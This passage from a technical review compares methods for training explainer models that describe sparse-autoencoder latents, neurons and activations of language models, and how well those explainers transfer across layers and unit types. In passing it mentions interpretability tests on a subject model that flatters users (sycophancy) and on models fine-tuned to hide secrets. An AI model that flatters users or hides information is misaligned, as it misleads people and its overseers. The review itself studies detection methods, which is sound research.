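Direct reuse works here. On two of the three sets, agreement is higher than on the training dictionary, but the two rows cover different latents, so this doesn't show that transfer improves the descriptions. Meng and colleagues applied their filter to each SAE separately, and the latents that passed in the smaller dictionary may be easier to describe. A smaller dictionary represents the same activations with fewer directions, so its latents are often broader, and broad concepts are easier to match under a lenient judge.

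The low-index set instead shows a drop of 24 points, far more than sampling error would produce even with only 200 latents. Meng and colleagues don't explain the drop. Since the sets differ so much in difficulty, neither the rises nor the drop measures the effect of changing dictionaries.

To measure that effect, someone would have to train a second explainer on the 65,000-latent SAE and test both explainers on the same latents. Meng and colleagues made this kind of comparison for their cross-model adapters but not for the second dictionary. Their result therefore shows that an explainer can be useful on a new dictionary, but not how much better a retrained one would do.

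The new dictionary also came from the same suite as the one the explainer trained on, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, and both SAEs describe the same layer of the same model. They probably share many directions, so some test latents may be near-copies of training latents. Meng and colleagues kept training and test latents apart within the larger dictionary, but this does not remove near-copies between the two dictionaries. They also do not report results for a nearest-neighbor lookup, which did well in Li and colleagues' experiment and might do well here. An SAE with a different architecture or from a different developer would be a harder test, but Meng and colleagues say they have not tried other architectures.

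Another of their experiments gives some evidence against pure lookup. They injected two decoder directions at once, each at half strength. Latents for exhaustion and deadlines produced "deadlines and exhaustion", and latents for love and coffee produced "love of coffee". Lookup would have returned only one of the two labels. However, these are selected examples, and the paper gives no success rate.

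### Training on the subject's own activations

An explainer that imitates labels will also learn their mistakes. *SAEExplainer* describes a way to correct for this by checking descriptions against the subject model. Its training begins like that of the other explainers, with Neuronpedia labels and a decoder direction that enters after the second layer. It then continues with latents whose labels the explainer has not seen:

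1. The explainer writes six candidate descriptions of a latent.
2. Another language model writes four texts to fit each candidate.
3. The subject model processes the texts, and the candidate's score is the highest activation of the latent on any of them.
4. The best candidate becomes the preferred description. The rejected one is normally the best of those that scored at least 15% lower, so that it still looks plausible.

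The researchers drop latents for which no candidate produces a strong activation or all candidates score about the same. They then train on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. With $y_w$ as the preferred description and $y_l$ as the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),$$

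where $\pi$ is the explainer in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the two may drift apart. Afterwards, the improved explainer writes new candidates for a second round.

The descriptions tend to become more specific. For one Llama latent, the explainer wrote "references to naval ships and their specifications" after training on labels, and none of the texts based on this description activated the latent strongly. After the second round, the description mentioned the commissioning and cancellation of Royal Navy ships, and all of the texts activated the latent strongly. The explainer can also do better than the labels it was trained on. On held-out latents from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 46% of texts based on its second-round descriptions activated the latent strongly, compared with 21% for those training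 labels, which were Neuronpedia's defaults.

This measure is close to the training reward, though the researchers used different prompts for the two. Rewarding the strongest activation also favors narrow descriptions that cover only the best trigger. In one experiment, raising the number of candidates from 2 to 10 improved the share of successful texts but steadily lowered a score for how well the description fits the latent's effect on the subject's output.

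The held-out test also covers little of the dictionary. For Gemma-2-9B, the two training stages together used 15,000 of the SAE's 16,384 latents, and testing used 300 of the rest. That is enough to show generalization, but an explainer trained on over 90% of a dictionary saves little work unless it can also describe other dictionaries, which *SAEExplainer* does not report testing.

### Training on reconstruction

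Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, do without unit labels altogether. Their natural language autoencoders describe raw activations, using two models that work together. A *verbalizer* reads an activation $h$ and writes an explanation $z$, and a *reconstructor* reads only $z$ and tries to rebuild $h$. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2,$$

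where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. An explanation counts as good if it contains enough information to recover the activation. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

The reconstructor learns by regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training favors those that lead to the most accurate reconstructions.

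Starting this training from scratch fails because a model that has never received an activation in place of a word writes nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read many text snippets and list what a language model would be representing at the end of each one. Fine-tuning both models on these summaries brought the variance explained to 0.3 or 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The written examples still influence the explanations, which keep the style of Claude's summaries even after reinforcement learning.

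The loss does not require explanations to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the explanations became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. Trained verbalizers also invent details, such as naming a specific king when the text mentions only his dynasty. These errors usually fit the text's general theme. Their rate stayed about flat over training, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more accurate details.

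The method also requires a lot of compute. Training on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s, and each explanation is about 500 tokens long.

One experiment tested an autoencoder on content missing from its training text. The subject was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the autoencoder on generic text with none of these documents, and its explanations still sometimes named the study. Both of the autoencoder's models had started as copies of this version of Haiku, so they already contained the knowledge, and training on generic text was enough for it to appear in the explanations. An explainer built on a different model would not have started with this knowledge.

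They also fine-tuned verbalizers for Claude Opus 4.6 to answer questions about activations. These verbalizers did better than Opus 4.6 given only the question training. But more reinforcement learning did not reliably help, and the version trained only on summaries sometimes did best. A simpler method, first training the model to reproduce the text just before an activation, often worked about as well. So verbalizers learn something they can reuse on another task, but it may not depend on the reconstruction training.

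### What ties each explainer to a subject and a layer

| Explainer | Where the vector enters | What training changes | Layers per explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Embedding layer | All weights, or a LoRA | 31 of 32 |
| Meng and colleagues | The SAE's own layer | The layers above it | One |
| *SAEExplainer* | After the second layer | A LoRA | One |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Embedding layer | Verbalizer and reconstructor | One |

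Li and colleagues' explainer is the least tied to a particular layer, because they trained a single model on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B for which Neuronpedia had labels. Like any explainer that reads vectors, it is still tied to its subject model.

Meng and colleagues trained separate explainers for 12 SAEs across three sizes of Gemma 3, each with its own injection layer and its own frozen layers below. Their result on the second dictionary suggests that these explainers are specific to a layer more than to a particular SAE.

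*SAEExplainer* inserts the vector after the explainer's second layer, whichever subject-model layer it came from, so the design would accept latents from any layer. Each trained explainer is tied to one layer because its training data covers one layer at a time. The researchers leave backbones that differ in width from the subject model to future work.

Natural language autoencoders are the explainers most closely tied to one subject model and layer. Both of an autoencoder's models start as copies of the subject, and the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one it reconstructs, so a new layer would need at least a new reconstructor. Work on open models keeps this arrangement. For example, the baseline in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reads only layer 24 of Qwen3-8B.

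The verbalizer can run without its reconstructor, so researchers can try it on activations from outside its training. So far they have mainly used activations from fine-tuned copies of the subject model, as in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) and *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026). In principle, the reconstructor could help test this transfer, because it can measure, without a reference label, how much of a new activation an explanation preserves.

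## Moving an explainer to other layers

Every layer of a transformer produces residual stream vectors of the same width, so an explainer that reads vectors can accept one from any layer, but it may not be able to interpret that vector. Researchers have trained most of these explainers on a single layer, and a model can have dozens of layers.

Explainers that read text exemplars mostly avoid this problem because their prompts have the same format for every layer. But Transluce's scores for Llama's neurons dipped near layer 11, so depth can affect scores even when the explainer receives no vector.

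### Why layers might share a space, and why they might not

Write $x^{(l)}$ for the residual stream entering layer $l$ and $u^{(l)}$ for everything that layer's two blocks add to it. Then

$$x^{(l+k)} = x^{(l)} + \sum_{j=l}^{l+k-1} u^{(j)}.$$

Whatever a layer writes stays in the residual stream until a later layer writes something that cancels it. If layer 10 marks a text about ducks by adding a direction $d$, $d$ will normally still be part of the vector at layer 15. Later blocks that use this information have to read it along $d$. Chen and colleagues relied on this when they used an early layer of Llama-2 to read vectors from late layers.

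One reason an explainer might transfer poorly to other layers is that vectors in the residual stream tend to grow longer as layers add to them. This matters little for the explainers of Karvonen and colleagues and Meng and colleagues, which rescale every vector before injection.

A change of direction is more serious. Suppose the updates between two layers add up to a vector $r$ times as long as the original and at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the old and new residual streams is then

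$$\cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}},$$

which is about 0.71 for $r = 1$ and 0.32 for $r = 3$. The original information is still there, but the explainer has to pick it out from much more that is new. SAE latents can change too. An SAE trained on a later layer may find a "ducks" latent whose decoder direction combines $d$ with whatever the layers in between added.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that the first layer's residual stream is very unlike the others, and that similarity between neighboring layers is fairly stable after that. They suggest this is why adding vectors after the second layer worked better than replacing token embeddings in their runs on Qwen3-8B, although they did not test this formally. These similarities also suggest that an explainer could move a few layers more easily than across the whole model, since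 small changes between neighboring layers can add up.

Finally, layers at different depths represent different kinds of information. Early layers mostly represent the words in the recent input, while the last layers prepare the next token. A late latent might fire on texts with little in common except that a closing bracket is likely to come next. An explainer trained on early latents would have been trained to describe the text so far, but not what follows it.

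### Removing the layer label

Li and colleagues trained one explainer on latents from 31 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, with the layer number in every prompt. To see whether the explainer used the number, they removed it from 100 test prompts or replaced it with a wrong one. They then compared the first 10 tokens of each new description with those of the original. Without the number, 77.3% of the tokens matched, and with a wrong number 75.2% did. The descriptions probably agreed in meaning more often than that, because rewording counts as a mismatch.

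They suggest that the explainer does not need to know the layer, provided that SAEs at different layers have roughly similar latent spaces. But the explainer might also be able to infer the layer from the vector itself. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave Llama an activation and the text behind it, and trained it to name the token and the group of layers that the activation came from, which it did correctly 98.7% of the time. This was easier than recognizing the layer of an SAE latent, because the activations were averages over groups of eight layers and the model could see the text. Still, if the explainer can recognize a latent's layer, it may have learned to read each part of the model differently without needing the label.

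Li and colleagues removed the label from the prompt, but the explainer had trained on thousands of latents from every layer in the test. In either case, the test did not include an unseen layer.

Layer 3 was the only layer missing from training, because Neuronpedia had no labels for it. It is missing from the latent test for the same reason. Simulation scoring needs no reference labels, so someone could still run the trained explainer on layer 3 latents and score its descriptions. This would take little effort, but it would be an easy test of generalization because the explainer trained on the layers on both sides.

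Li and colleagues also cite their nearest-neighbor lookup as evidence for a shared space. They say searching the training latents of all layers works better than searching only the test latent's own layer. But the results table they cite has only the all-layer score. When they repeated the comparison on Gemma-2-9B, lookup scored 32.4 across all layers and 33.1 within the same layer. Each score has a standard error of about 0.8, so there is no sign that searching all layers helps.

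The Gemma result is still consistent with some sharing between layers. The all-layer search can return labels from dozens of other layers, and it should have scored clearly lower if those labels were usually wrong. This evidence is weak if the nearest latent rarely came from another layer, and the paper does not report how often it did.

### A test on unseen layers

Karvonen and colleagues trained explainers called activation oracles on raw activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the subject model, with a third of the examples from each depth. They then tested the oracles on activations from depths not used in training, using yes-or-no classification questions such as whether a headline is about China.

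| Depth of the activations | In training? | Classification performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 10% | No | Much worse |
| 25%, 50% and 75% | Yes | Strong |
| 33% and 66% | No | Strong |

This is direct evidence that an explainer can work on a layer it was not trained on. However, both unseen layers where it worked lie between layers in the training data. The two where it failed lie below the training range, and the test included no layer above that range. The result therefore supports interpolation between training layers but provides little evidence about the last quarter of the model.

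Karvonen and colleagues point out two possible causes of the failure at 0% and 10%. These activations are unlike those the oracle was trained on, and they also contain less of the information needed to answer the questions. For example, at the start of the model, the vector for the last word of a headline contains almost no information from the words before it, so no explainer could recover the topic from that vector, however well trained.

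Training a second oracle on the early layers would help separate the two causes. If it also did badly, the information is probably missing, and if it did well, the first oracle had failed to transfer. A simple linear classifier trained at each depth would check whether the information is present with less compute.

A third possibility is that the oracle picks up the information but is biased toward one answer. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, where the subject model tells users what they want to hear, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing. But when they compared the probabilities the oracle gave to "Yes" and "No", they got an AUC of 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 0.5. The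 oracle had therefore picked up information that its answers didn't show. An unfamiliar layer could easily cause a similar bias, so a test on unseen layers should report the AUC as well as accuracy.

Classification is also a fairly lenient test. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle gave similar results on classification questions at two of its training depths, 50% and 75%. On models fine-tuned to hide a secret, it did worse at 75% for all three kinds of secret. An oracle that transfers well to a new layer on yes-or-no questions may therefore do much worse there on open-ended ones.

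### How scores change with depth

Several groups have compared explainers at different depths, but nearly all of them trained on each layer they tested. Their results show how well retraining works at each layer, but don't directly measure transfer. They are still useful for comparison, because a low score on an unseen layer is weak evidence of poor transfer if an explainer trained on that layer would also score low.

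Meng and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each of four layers in three sizes of Gemma 3. The table shows reference agreement on their main test set after training on 12,000 labeled latents. I converted the layer numbers to approximate depths.

| Depth | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 19.6% | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| 50% | 18.7% | 29.4% | 39.4% |
| 65% | 8.9% | 21.9% | 40.3% |
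| 85% | 3.9% | 11.2% | 24.5% |

Agreement falls sharply toward the end of all three models. The small rise in the 27B model between 50% and 65% depth is well within sampling error for 1,000 test latents and a single training run. Increasing the training data to 24,000 labeled latents raised the 27B explainer's agreement at 65% depth from 40.3% to 46.9%, which halved its gap to the explainer at 26% depth. At 85% depth, agreement rose only from 24.5% to 26.7%.

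*SAEExplainer*, which also describes SAE latents, found a different pattern when it tested Gemma-2-9B at depths of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. It measured how often texts written from a description activated the latent, how well the description identified activating inputs (the input score), and how well it matched the latent's effect on the model's output (the output score). All three were highest at 30% and dipped at 50%. Toward the end of the model, the input score recovered to above 80%, while the output score fell to its lowest value at 90%.

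For raw activations, the best layers come later. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports results for six layers of Qwen3-4B, with a separate adapter trained for each. Performance improved from the early to the middle layers, and the explainer's output for layer 27, three quarters of the way through the model, had the highest word overlap with the reference answers. The differences between layers were small, and the explainer learned something useful at all six.

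Bauer and colleagues found a similar peak while trying to improve the activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues. They were mainly concerned that oracles invent details, give vague answers, and can often succeed by reconstructing the surrounding text and answering from that. They therefore used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write new training questions. It split a passage of the subject model's own reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's words but might be answerable from its activations. The researchers also trained the oracle to predict tokens of the subject's own reasoning instead of web text, gave it more layers, and injected vectors more strongly.

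The four changes together raised the score on AObench, the paper's set of 11 tasks, from 0.244 to 0.435. Scores are adjusted so that guessing gives zero. The new questions produced the largest single gain, 0.066.

The choice of layer had a smaller effect. The best single layer, layer 22 at 62% depth, scored 0.025 higher than layer 18 at 50%. An oracle that received layers 21 to 25 together gained 0.05. Bauer and colleagues say that most of the benefit comes from choosing a layer about 65% of the way through, and that the best depth may vary with the model and the task.

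The gain from five layers may come from giving the oracle five times as many vectors, rather than from different information in neighboring layers. Bauer and colleagues found elsewhere that hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of activations they supplied from different positions in the text. A fairer comparison would be between an oracle given activations from five layers at one position and an oracle given activations from one layer at five positions.

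### Why the best depth differs

| Work | Unit | Where the vector enters the explainer | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | SAE latents | The SAE's own layer | 26% |
| *SAEExplainer* | SAE latents | After the second layer | 30% |
| Bauer and colleagues | Raw activations | After the second layer | 62% |
| *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | Raw activations | Embedding layer, through an adapter | 75% |

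The task probably explains much of the difference between latents and raw activations. To describe a latent, the explainer only has to name the pattern that its direction represents, which is easier when the pattern is a particular word or phrase, as it often is in early layers. Questions about raw activations depend on what the subject model has computed by that layer. For example, one AObench task is to predict the answer the subject would give if someone interrupted its reasoning. An early layer can't contain that answer if the subject hasn't computed it yet.

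The training labels also matter, because an explainer trained on Neuronpedia's labels will tend to describe inputs even for latents that are better understood through their effect on the output. This could be why *SAEExplainer*'s input score stays high near the end of Gemma-2-9B while its output score falls. The latents there may be no harder to interpret, but the labels describe their inputs, which are less informative than their effects on the output.

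The amount of computation left after injection matters most in Meng and colleagues' method, which injects each latent at its own layer and trains only the layers above. In the 27B model, about 45 layers remain to turn the direction into words after injection at 26% depth, but only about eight remain at 85%, and in the 1B model about three. Late explainers therefore have less computation and fewer weights to train. *SAEExplainer* injects every latent after the second layer, so the number of remaining layers is the same for latents from every depth, and its input score holds up at 90% depth. This fits the idea that the late decline in Gemma 3 comes largely from the injection method, though the models, SAEs and scores also differ. Meng and colleagues mention the remaining computation as a possible cause, along with differences between the SAEs.

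Injecting early also has a drawback, because the explainer must learn either to carry a direction from a late layer up to the layers that can use it or to translate it. Someone could measure this trade-off by training two explainers on the same late latents, one with early injection and one with injection at the latents' own layer.

Some layers are also harder to describe. *SAEExplainer* compares five methods on two layers of Gemma-2-27B, and all five do much worse on the second. The share of generated texts that activated the latent fell from 54% to 27% for the trained explainer, and from 44% to 19% for descriptions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from text exemplars. Claude never received a vector, so its drop cannot come from trouble interpreting vectors from that layer. The latents there may be less coherent or harder to trigger with a short text.

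### An experiment for SAE latents

None of the three explainers of SAE latents discussed here has a published result on a layer missing from its training. Their data would make such a test fairly easy. The setup of Li and colleagues is the most convenient, because it covers nearly every layer with one explainer and one collection of SAEs. The test could train four explainers on equal numbers of latents:

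1. One trains on all labeled layers.
2. One trains on all except layer 16.
3. One trains on all except layers 12 to 20.
4. One trains only on layers below 12.

All four explainers would then describe the same held-out latents from layer 16. The second explainer would test a gap of one layer, the third would test a wider gap with training layers on both sides, and the fourth would test extrapolation to deeper layers. Repeating the test with layers near the start and end of the model would show whether the middle layers are unusually easy.

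Near-copies of a latent in neighboring layers are the main thing to control for, so the comparison needs a nearest-neighbor lookup that searches only the layers in each explainer's training data. With $S$ for the score on the test latents, a useful summary is

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{held out}} - S_{\text{lookup}}}{S_{\text{all layers}} - S_{\text{lookup}}}.$$

If the explainer trained on all layers scored 76, lookup scored 58 and the explainer trained without layer 16 scored 70, then $R = 12/18 \approx 0.67$. The explainer would have kept two thirds of its advantage over lookup without any examples from layer 16. An $R$ near zero would mean it did no better there than copying labels.

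The layer number in the prompt could also cause errors if the explainer never saw that number in training. To check for this, researchers could run each test with the true number, with the number of the nearest training layer, and with no number.

If an explainer fails on layer 16, researchers could investigate why by fitting a linear map from layer 16 to the nearest training layer, using activations of both layers on ordinary text, and applying it to the decoder directions before injection. If scores recover, the two layers hold similar information along different directions, and a small map is enough. If they don't, the new layer probably contains kinds of latents that the explainer never learned to describe, and the explainer needs labeled examples from that layer. Li and colleagues reached most of their final score with about a thousand examples per layer, and an explainer already trained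 on neighboring layers may need fewer.

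## From SAE latents to neurons, transcoder features and raw activations

Most explainers that take a unit's vector as input were trained on decoder directions from residual-stream SAEs. They can also accept MLP neurons and transcoder features, which have vectors of the same width. But each of these units has more than one vector, and the right one to inject depends on whether the explainer should describe what triggers the unit or what the unit does.

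### Read vectors and write vectors

A *read vector* helps determine when a unit fires, and a *write vector* is what the unit adds when it does. For an SAE latent, these are its encoder and decoder vectors. An SAE has to reconstruct its input activation, so a latent that detects a direction generally has to add roughly the same direction back. This is why *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) could treat decoder vectors as the "feature directions" of an activation. It is also why an explainer can learn to name a latent's trigger from its write vector.

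Nothing forces a neuron to write what it reads. A gated neuron has two read vectors, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$, and one write vector, $w_{\text{down}}$. Its activation is $\text{SiLU}(g)\,u$, where $g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot z$, $u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot z$, $z$ is the block's normalized input and $\text{SiLU}(g) = g/(1+e^{-g})$. When $g$ is large, $\text{SiLU}(g)$ is close to $g$, so the activation is about

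$$gu = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[\big((w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}) \cdot z\big)^2 - \big((w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}) \cdot z\big)^2\right].$$

This is why Shabalin and Piotrowski could summarize each sign of a neuron's activation with one input direction. Inputs along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ make the activation strongly positive, and inputs along $w_{\text{gate}} - w_{\text{up}}$ make it strongly negative. The order of the subtraction matters for injection because rescaling discards a vector's original length but keeps its sign. Meng and colleagues found that reversing a decoder direction changes the description's meaning.

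Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the directions that neurons read and write in 12 models. *Enrichment* neurons write roughly a direction they read, *depletion* neurons write roughly the opposite of one, and *orthogonal output* neurons write a direction unrelated to either read vector. In every model, the median cosine similarity between the read vector $w_{\text{up}}$ and the write vector $w_{\text{down}}$ was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. The error from injecting write vectors would therefore probably change with depth, because a write vector often points toward part of the trigger in early layers and more often points away from it in the last ones.

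A transcoder feature is simpler, with one read vector for the MLP block's input and one write vector for its output. Before the MLP reads the residual stream, a normalization step rescales it and, in many models, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Anyone who injects a read vector as a residual stream direction should first multiply it by the same weights.

### A neuron that fires before "Dublin"

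Suppose the residual stream has three orthogonal unit directions, where $a$ means that the text has mentioned Ireland, $b$ that it concerns a capital city, and $c$ that the next word is "Dublin". A hypothetical neuron has $w_{\text{up}} = a$, $w_{\text{gate}} = b$ and $w_{\text{down}} = c$. The table shows how the neuron responds to one sentence, alongside the activations a simulator might predict from two descriptions.

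| | The | capital | of | Ireland | is | Dublin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, $u$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Capital city, $g$ | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Neuron's activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.9 | 11.8 | 0 |
| Predicted from "the word Dublin" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Predicted from "Ireland's capital, before its name" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 0 |

On "is", the activation is $\text{SiLU}(4) \times 3 \approx 11.8$. The neuron adds $11.8c$, which makes "Dublin" more likely as the next word, but it does not activate on "Dublin" itself.

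An explainer trained on SAE latents will probably write something like "the word Dublin" when $c$ is injected. This is a reasonable description of the neuron's effect, but its simulation score is about −0.25, compared with 0.94 for the description of the trigger. The explainer scores poorly despite reading the vector correctly, because the simulation score tests how well a description captures the neuron's trigger, while $c$ represents its effect.

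Injecting $a + b$ would be better. When Meng and colleagues injected two directions at once, their explainer could name both concepts, so here it might write "Ireland and capital cities". But this neuron fires only when both concepts are present, whereas a transcoder feature with $a + b$ as its encoder vector and a low threshold would fire on either. The explainer couldn't distinguish the two units, because the injected vector would be the same for both.

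### Describing effects as well as triggers

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, show how often triggers and effects come apart in real models. They used prompted models instead of trained explainers, and compared descriptions from text exemplars with two kinds of output-centric description:

- **VocabProj** multiplies a unit's write vector by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. GPT-4o mini then writes a description from the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens.
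- **TokenChange** holds the unit at a high activation while the model processes random texts, and describes the tokens whose scores change most.

They tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the subject model wrote three sets of texts, each with a different unit amplified, and a judge had to pick the set that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

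On residual stream latents from Gemma-2 2B, descriptions from exemplars passed the output test 49% of the time and VocabProj descriptions passed 57% of the time. On the input test for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neurons, the rates were 86% for exemplars and 71% for VocabProj. A neuron has some activation on nearly every token, so an unrelated description would pass this input test about half the time. VocabProj exceeded that baseline, so write vectors carry information about what triggers these neurons, though less than exemplars do.

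Another experiment by Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggests that this information depends heavily on the type of unit. They took Gemma-2 2B latents that had never fired on Neuronpedia's texts and tried to activate them with prompts based on the two output-centric methods. They succeeded for 62% of latents from residual stream SAEs, but for only 9% of latents from SAEs on the MLP blocks. This was a lenient test, since they tried about 1,600 prompts per latent, and a larger share of the MLP latents may be unable to fire. Still, the gap is what one would expect if write vectors predict triggers much better in the residual stream than in MLP blocks.

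The researchers also compared 100 pairs of descriptions by hand, half for residual stream latents and half for MLP latents, using only latents whose descriptions had passed both tests. In 41% of pairs, the descriptions were similar. In 23%, the output description was a more general version of the other. The remaining 36% covered different aspects of the latent. For one MLP latent, the description based on exemplars was "political events and milestones", while the one based on the write vector was about days, weeks and months.

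A unit may need two descriptions, one of what triggers it and one of its effect on the output. For example, one unit fires on texts about business competition and promotes words about war, which makes sense given phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". An explainer for neurons or transcoder features should therefore probably receive both the input and output vectors and answer separate questions about trigger and effect. Labeling the effects would take little compute, because VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication and one prompt per unit. But VocabProj works poorly in early layers and can't describe anything that tokens don't express, such as a position in the text. No one seems to have published an explainer trained on such labels.

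### A reported failure on other components

Li and colleagues trained their explainer on residual stream latents from nearly every layer. A footnote in their paper reports the closest thing to a direct test on other units. In early experiments, they also tried vectors from other components of the subject model, but the explainers "struggled to reproduce these explanations". They suspect that a vector has to enter the explainer at the same type of location it came from. Their explainer receives vectors at the embedding layer, the start of the residual stream.

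This is weak evidence because Li and colleagues give no scores and name neither the components nor the vectors they used. They also don't make clear whether they trained explainers on the new vectors or only tested existing explainers on them. If they did train on the new vectors, the result is more worrying than failed transfer, because even retraining would not have been enough.

Their hypothesis is plausible for vectors from inside an MLP block. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden layer has 14,336 coordinates and its residual stream has 4,096, so these vectors need a projection to fit. The hypothesis is less convincing for vectors that attention or MLP blocks write, because those blocks add their outputs directly to the residual stream. If Li and colleagues used write vectors with labels that described triggers, the mismatch in the Dublin example could explain the failure instead. Training one explainer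 on read vectors and another on write vectors of the same transcoder features, with the same trigger labels, could separate the two explanations.

### From latents to activations and differences

Li and colleagues trained their explainer only on SAE latents, then measured how well it transferred to two other kinds of residual stream vector. These were full activations from web text and differences between the activations of two nearly identical prompts, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". The table shows simulation scores multiplied by 100.

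| Method | SAE latents | Full activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Nearest-neighbor lookup | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained reading, best of five | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Gain over untrained reading | 8.7 | 6.4 | 11.0 |

Training on latents clearly helps with both new types, full activations and differences. Compared with the gain over untrained reading on latents, the gain is somewhat smaller on full activations and larger on differences. The standard errors are all below one point, so noise is unlikely to explain the gains. These figures may understate the benefit of training, because the untrained score is the best of five attempts.

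Full activations are probably easier to score well on than latents, since both of the simpler methods also score higher on them. The explainer's higher score on activations therefore doesn't mean that it describes them better. A description scores well if it predicts which tokens have similar activations, even if it leaves out some of what the vector represents. A full activation may represent the current word, the topic of the text and a guess at the next word all at once, and an explainer trained on short labels for single patterns is likely to mention only one of these.

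A difference between two activations is more like a latent in this respect, since most of what the two prompts share cancels out. This could be why training helped more on differences. The absolute score is still low, perhaps because the difference between Paris and Rome points toward one city and away from the other, and a short label can mention only the city it points toward.

Transfer to full activations also took a lot of training data. With 1,024 labeled latents per layer, the explainer scored about 44 on activations, which is 89% of its final score but barely above untrained reading. Nearly all of the gain over untrained reading came from the remaining labels. On the same two tests, an explainer built from Qwen3-8B scored well below untrained reading.

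### Between latents and topic vectors

*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* is the only one of these studies that measured transfer in both directions between two types of labeled vector, SAE latents and topic vectors. To make each topic vector, the researchers ran a prompt such as "Tell me about bananas" through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, took the layer 19 activation at the end of the prompt, and subtracted the average over all 49,637 topics. Steering vectors, which push a model toward some behavior, are often made by subtracting activations in a similar way.

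This method trains small maps in front of a frozen model. The simplest map multiplies the vector by one number and adds a fixed vector, for 4,097 parameters, while the largest multiplies it by a full matrix and has 16.8 million. The researchers scored latents by hit rate, which is how often a text written from a description activated the latent, and by detection F1, which measures how well a description separates activating texts from others. For topics, they used recall, the share of descriptions that matched the right topic better than any other topic.

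| Map | Trained on | Latents, hit rate | Latents, detection F1 | Topics, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Nothing | 30.1% | 0.577 | 1.3% |
| Scale and shift | Latents | 46.1% | 0.706 | 8.7% |
| Scale, shift and low-rank matrix | Latents | 44.6% | 0.722 | 0.8% |
| Scale and shift | Topics | 39.3% | 0.519 | 79.4% |
| Full matrix | Topics | 22.1% | 0.362 | 93.7% |

Maps trained on latents mostly failed to transfer to topics. The simplest map scored 8.7%, which was better than no training but far below the 79.4% it reached when trained on topics. The somewhat larger map did no better than an untrained one.

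In the other direction, from topics to latents, the result depends on the map and the score. The simplest map, trained only on topics, raised the hit rate on latents by nine points but had a lower detection F1 than no training. The full matrix was best on topics but did worse than no training on both scores for latents. The researchers' explanation is that more than 90% of the variation among topic vectors lies in about 200 of the 4,096 dimensions, while latents use nearly all of them. A full matrix trained on topics therefore learns almost nothing about most of the directions that latents use.

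The gain on latents from training on topics also didn't replicate on a second model, Gemma-2-9B-IT. The untrained method had a hit rate of 28.5%, and the three maps trained on topics had rates between 16.5% and 26.1%.

The researchers then tested both trained maps on raw activations, using prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. To complete "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", the model has to get from the book to Plato and from Plato to Athens. They generated descriptions at every layer and token for 500 such prompts and checked whether any description named the intermediate entity. The map trained on topics named it for 91.0% of prompts, compared with 66.4% for the map trained on latents and 56.4% for the untrained method.

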